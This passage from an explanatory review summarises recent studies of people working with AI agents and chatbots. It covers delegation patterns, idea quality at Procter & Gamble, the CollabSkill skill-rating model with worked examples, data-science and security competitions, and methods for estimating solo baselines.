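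The differences between the two groups would produce only tiny effects. A text lead of 0.33 points would raise the click rate by about 0.002 percentage points, compared with an average rate of 0.15 per cent. The weaker images would add about 4 cents to a click that cost over 11 dollars. The field test could hardly have detected either effect, so the two effects need not have cancelled out to produce similar results.

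### Delegation and talk about the task

People paired with an agent sent 62 per cent more messages than people paired with another person. A larger share of their messages was about the task, and a smaller share was social or emotional. In one example, a person simply asked the agent for a picture of a professional at a desk. In a human pair, one partner apologised for a delay while getting coffee, and the other told them to take their time.

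People working with an agent also made 62 per cent fewer edits to the text themselves. The agent wrote 58 per cent of the text, while a human partner's average share is 50 per cent by definition. Mixed pairs that delegated more produced better text but showed no clear difference in images, which is consistent with the agent being better at writing than at judging pictures. These pairs also produced fewer advertisements, and the advertisements were more similar to each other.

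Task-focused talk was related to performance differently in each group. The table uses the regression to compare someone whose messages were all about the task with someone who sent none about it.

| Predicted difference | Human pairs | Mixed pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advertisements per person | −4.2 | +0.5 |
| Text rating | −0.42 | +0.33 |
| Image rating | −0.27 | +0.24 |

The predicted productivity gain within mixed pairs is only half an advertisement. The paper's text gives the effect as 4.69, but that is the difference between the two groups' slopes. The result for quality is more interesting. Small talk may help two people coordinate, as Ju and Aral suggest, while an agent gets little from it.

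The researchers randomised the partner but not how much people delegated or talked, so people who were already good at the task may have used the agent differently. The agent's instructions probably also affected the amount of talk and delegation, because an agent that has to ask before acting will prompt more messages and orders. Of the agent's partners, 94.5 per cent recognised it as an AI. These people delegated more, but they may also have been more experienced with AI.

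### AI in place of a colleague

Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, tested people working alone but not the AI alone. Between May and July 2024, 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, worked on real product problems from their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a GPT-4 chatbot. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

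During a one-day online workshop, each person or pair proposed five ideas, chose one and developed it. Experts who didn't know how the participants had worked scored the results from 1 to 10. The table gives gains over people alone in standard deviations, which measure how much those people's scores varied.

| Arm | Gain in quality | Approximate percentage gain | Solutions in the top tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
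| Person alone | – | – | 5.8% |
| Two people | +0.24 | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| Person with AI | +0.37 | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 10.2% | 15.0% |

A person with AI did about as well as two people without it, which is augmentation with half the labour. AI added 0.37 for a person alone but only about 0.15 for a pair, and the gain for a pair could easily be chance. From the difference between these gains, Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that about 60 per cent of AI's benefit to a person alone came from replacing what a colleague would provide. They call this split indicative, and it is very rough because the gain for a pair is so uncertain.

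The AI seems to have replaced a colleague's breadth of knowledge in particular. Researchers working alone tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose market-oriented ones, but this difference largely disappeared when they used AI. People who seldom developed new products gained 0.32 standard deviations from AI and only 0.02 from a human partner. AI users' mood also improved more during the task than that of people working alone without it.

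A human colleague was more useful than AI for choosing among ideas. Pairs without AI picked the best of their five ideas about half the time, compared with about 37 per cent for participants with AI. A random choice would be right 20 per cent of the time. The ideas AI users chose were still better on average, because AI had improved all five. *The Cybernetic Teammate* suggests that a chatbot's agreeable replies may weaken people's judgement, or that people know ideas less well when they didn't develop them alone.

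Pairs with AI had the most solutions in the top tenth, at about two and a half times the rate for people alone, but their lead over pairs without AI wasn't statistically significant. The result gives firms that need only a few excellent ideas some reason to keep people working in pairs.

The study had no AI-only group, so we can't tell how much the people added to what the chatbot wrote. Many participants took more than three quarters of their final sentences from it. Given only the brief, GPT-4 might have scored about as well, or it might have proposed something that anyone at the company could see wouldn't work. The chatbot also only responded to prompts and didn't edit the proposal directly, so it replaced a colleague's knowledge more than their initiative.

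### Separating the worker's skill from the agent's

An agent can look good because it happened to work with capable people. In *CollabSkill*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the agent's contribution from the person's. They recruited 93 freelancers, who completed 386 sessions on tasks from their own occupations, such as preparing spreadsheets, slides or legal documents. Each session used one of five agents, chosen at random. The researchers also ran three of the agents alone on the same tasks, but they did not test people working alone.

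Their model treats a session's score, $y$, as the agent's skill plus the worker's skill plus noise:

$$y = s_A + s_H + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \beta^2).$$

The system keeps an average and a variance for each skill. The variance is larger when it knows less. After a session, the system compares the actual score with the one it predicted and divides the surprise between the agent and the worker. If their estimates start out independent, the agent's share is

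$$K_A = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_H^2 + \beta^2},$$

and the worker's share, $K_H$, has $\sigma_H^2$ on top instead.

Suppose the system has a lot of data on the agent but little on the worker. In this invented example, it estimates the agent's skill at 70 with a variance of 16 and the worker's at 5 with a variance of 64, and the noise has a variance of 20. It predicts a score of 75, but the team gets 85. The system divides the extra 10 points in proportion to the variances, attributing 1.6 to the agent, 6.4 to the worker and 2 to noise.

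| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's skill | 70 | 71.6 |
| Variance of that estimate | 16 | 13.4 |
| Worker's skill | 5 | 11.4 |
| Variance of that estimate | 64 | 23.0 |

The worker gets four times as much credit as the agent because the system's estimate of the worker was less certain. The system also tracks how the two estimates depend on each other, so if the worker later does badly with a different agent, it lowers the worker's estimate and raises the first agent's by about 0.44 points for every point the worker loses. The system can therefore compare agents that the same worker has used.

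The model assumes that a good worker helps every agent equally. It has no term for how well a particular worker and agent suit each other, so if someone's habits fit Codex but not Claude Code, the difference counts as noise. The model could therefore leave out much of what makes a pair coordinate well.

### A different ranking with people

The published ranking subtracts three standard deviations from each agent's estimated skill, which penalises agents whose skill estimates are less certain. This table compares the three agents that people use from a text terminal. SWE-bench Verified tests agents on software repairs, and GDPval compares an agent's work with a professional's.

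| Agent | With people | Alone on the same tasks | SWE-bench Verified | GDPval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 74.8 | 77.2 | 71.4 | 42.5% |
| Codex (GPT-5.2) | 71.3 | 78.0 | 72.8 | 49.7% |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 3) | 69.6 | 79.4 | 69.6 | 40.3% |

Among Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, Claude Code ranked first when working with people, although Codex outscored it in every solo test. Gemini CLI scored highest when the agents did the study's tasks alone. Claude Cowork, which uses the same model as Claude Code but has a graphical interface for people who don't program, ranked first overall with 76.7. An agent's interface can therefore matter as well as its model.

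The reversal is plausible but less certain than the model's estimate suggests. The model puts the probability that Claude Cowork is ahead of Claude Code above 99.9 per cent, but when Shao and colleagues repeatedly resampled their sessions, Cowork came first only 71 per cent of the time. Codex's lead over Claude Code on the same tasks was also less than one point. The two automated graders were Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and either might favour its own work, but that bias would have affected the solo scores too.

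The researchers also compared each team's result with the same agent's solo result. The quarter of workers with the highest estimated skill beat the solo agent 74 per cent of the time, and the lowest quarter did so 27 per cent of the time. The skill estimates come from the same sessions as the wins, with about four sessions per worker, so lucky workers would also tend to land in the top quarter. The result therefore doesn't show that three out of four skilled workers would improve an agent's work in future. A fairer test would rank workers on some sessions and count their wins in others.

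Skill still seems to matter, though less strongly, on measures that don't depend on the scores. Workers who knew language models better before the study tended to have higher estimated skill (a correlation of about 0.30). Those who showed more of the behaviours in an index of skilled AI use also got better results (0.26). The number of prompts made almost no difference. Workers wrote about four per session, so many of them probably handed over most of the task instead of working alongside the agent.

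In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) use data on 667 people to estimate one ability for solving problems alone and another for solving them with AI, allowing for the difficulty of each problem. The two abilities are distinct, so hiring the best solo performer may not produce the best team. People who were better at working out another person's point of view did better with AI but not alone. When someone's perspective-taking varied from moment to moment, so did the quality of the AI's responses.

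### Newer agents with and without people

A few recent comparisons use stronger agents or test both people and agents working alone. CentaurEval, a coding benchmark designed for collaboration, tests a person alone, an agent alone and the two together. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, give its success rates as 18.89 per cent for people, 0.67 per cent for agents and 31.11 per cent for teams. Teams succeeded about 1.6 times as often as people alone, which is clear synergy. But the agents failed more than 99 per cent of the time on their own, which left people plenty to contribute, so we can infer little from this result about ordinary programming tasks that agents already do well.

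*AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared AI working alone with teams of people who used AI. Twenty-nine teams entered a ten-day data science competition in October 2025, with problems such as predicting hospital readmissions or insurance fraud. The researchers later ran AI systems on the same 17 problems, and most of these systems used newer models than were available to the teams. Entries were scored by their rank on each problem, from nearly 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and skipping a problem scored 0.

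| Entrant | Overall score |
| --- | --- |
| Best team | 0.86 |
| MorphMind, alone | 0.51 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7, alone | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.5, one attempt at writing each program | 0.42 |
| Median team | 0.16 |

The best AI system would have come ninth, ahead of most teams but behind the strongest. Neither result is a fair test of what the people added, because many teams may have lost points by skipping problems, which would make AI look better, and the teams had ten days and up to 100 submissions while the agents had ten minutes per problem, which would make the teams look better. Luo and colleagues conclude that collaboration beats either people or AI alone, but the competition had no comparison group working without AI. They also designed the problems so that standard methods would do poorly.

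Successful teams reportedly often diagnosed a model's weakness themselves, then had AI write the fix. Some compared patients' vital signs with medical norms, or added banking rules that weren't in the data. Others rejected complicated features AI had proposed, because these had lowered their scores. A few chose a model with a slightly worse validation score because they suspected that the better-scoring one wouldn't work on new data.

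In computer security, agents alone have done better against people. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) tested 12 agent configurations on fresh problems from a live competition. The strongest would have placed second among the top ten human teams, for about $96 in model fees. Advanced agents beat most teams in about a fifth of the time. But people and agents often struggled with different problems, so a mixed team could still have an advantage. The paper recommends that the agent do most of the work alone while people occasionally steer and check it.

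### Estimating the missing scores

A company that already uses mixed teams sees only their results. To learn whether to keep the teams, it has to repeat tasks with a person alone and with an agent alone. Repeating a task with a person alone may take an engineer a day, so Khosravi and Huo propose a way to repeat only some of the tasks.

They start with a small set of tasks done in all three ways and use it to predict the solo scores on other tasks. They then choose at random which tasks to repeat and correct the predictions with the results. For one task, the estimated gain over a solo baseline is

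$$\psi = T - \tilde{m} - \frac{R}{q}\left(Y - \tilde{m}\right).$$

$T$ is the team's score and $\tilde{m}$ is the predicted solo score. $q$ is the probability of repeating the task, $R$ is 1 if somebody repeats it and 0 otherwise, and $Y$ is the solo score from the repeat.

Suppose teams always score 0.8 and the method predicts that the agent alone would score 0.6, when it would score 0.7. The company repeats one task in five. On the other four, the estimated gain is 0.2, which is too high. On the repeated task, the correction is five times the prediction error of 0.1, so the estimated gain is 0.2 − 0.5, or −0.3. The average over the five tasks is 0.1, which is the true gain. A bad prediction makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

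The method allocates more of its budget where the solo score is hard to predict, where each repeat uses little of it, and to whichever baseline is harder to beat convincingly. In simulations where one baseline was clearly harder to beat, the method established in 77 per cent of trials that the team beat both, compared with 65 per cent for a standard method. When both were about equally hard to beat, it did slightly worse than the standard method, at 39 per cent compared with 44 per cent.

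A task is hard to repeat if its goal changed during the work. A designer may realise that she wants a plainer page only after seeing the agent's first version. An agent that then repeats the job alone from her original request has a worse brief than the team had, but one that is also given her later preference benefits from something the team discovered.

### Does the person's contribution shrink?

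Better agents leave fewer mistakes for people to fix, but people can still spoil good work. Suppose an agent alone succeeds in a share $A$ of tasks. Its partner repairs a share $f$ of its failures and spoils a share $g$ of its successes. The team then succeeds in

$$T = A + f(1-A) - gA.$$

If the person repairs 30 per cent of failures and spoils 5 per cent of successes, their contribution changes as follows:

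| Agent alone | Failures repaired | Successes spoiled | Team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 12 points | 3 points | 69% |
| 80% | 6 points | 4 points | 82% |
| 90% | 3 points | 4.5 points | 88.5% |

The person is equally skilled in every row, but once the agent succeeds more than about 86 per cent of the time, the agent does better alone than with the person. This is a reason to expect a smaller human role, and some evidence fits it. Khosravi and Huo reanalysed 8,723 judgements that clinicians made about chest X-rays or possible melanomas in six settings. In all six, clinicians with AI advice did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone.

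Agents may also need people less as teammates. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compares models with people in earlier studies of teamwork. On three of six tasks, every model succeeded in every run, though the result for one of these tasks includes only models that could solve it alone. When teammates had to pool information to work out who caused a car crash, all the frontier models got it right, compared with 93 per cent of the human groups. People and models worked in separate teams, so the results don't show what a person would add to a team with a model.

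The calculation assumes that a more capable agent can eventually remove every kind of failure, which is false if some failures come from information that only the person has, such as a traveller's unstated dislike of early flights. The agent could ask, but the traveller would then be contributing to the task.

Many benchmarks don't measure this contribution. CollabSkill's graders score work against a list of criteria that an AI system derives from the task description. A worker who knows what a particular client likes gets credit for using that knowledge only if it helps meet those criteria. A study can therefore find that people add little because its score leaves out what they know. In Collaborative Gym, users judged the results themselves, so their preferences counted, and they usually preferred the team's result to the agent's own.

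Some of the advantage that people get from local knowledge may not last. A better model could easily know the normal range for a patient's blood pressure, which was part of people's advantage in the data science competition. People who know a bank's unwritten lending practices will keep their advantage at least until somebody writes those practices down for the agent. In late 2025, according to a company report that Khosravi and Huo cite, Anthropic's employees used Claude often but could fully delegate only 0 to 20 per cent of their work. The figure is a year old, and it doesn't show whether the rest needed local knowledge, checking or a better model.

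People can also contribute by checking the agent's work, but they may check less as they come to trust it. In the CollabSkill study, workers in the lower half for estimated skill increased their trust in agents by 1.03 points after the tasks, compared with 0.16 for the upper half. The lower half's sessions had also gone less well, though their added trust could still be reasonable if an agent was better than they expected.

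A person's contribution can also be small because the agent makes poor use of it. *Scaling Collaborative Effort with Agents* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much more useful an agent becomes as its user puts in more effort. In the paper's case studies and simulations, leading agents often did poorly over many turns, which matters because people's goals are often incomplete at first and change along the way. If a traveller explains what she wants and the agent's next plan is no better, she may have had nothing useful to add, or the agent may have failed to use what she told it.
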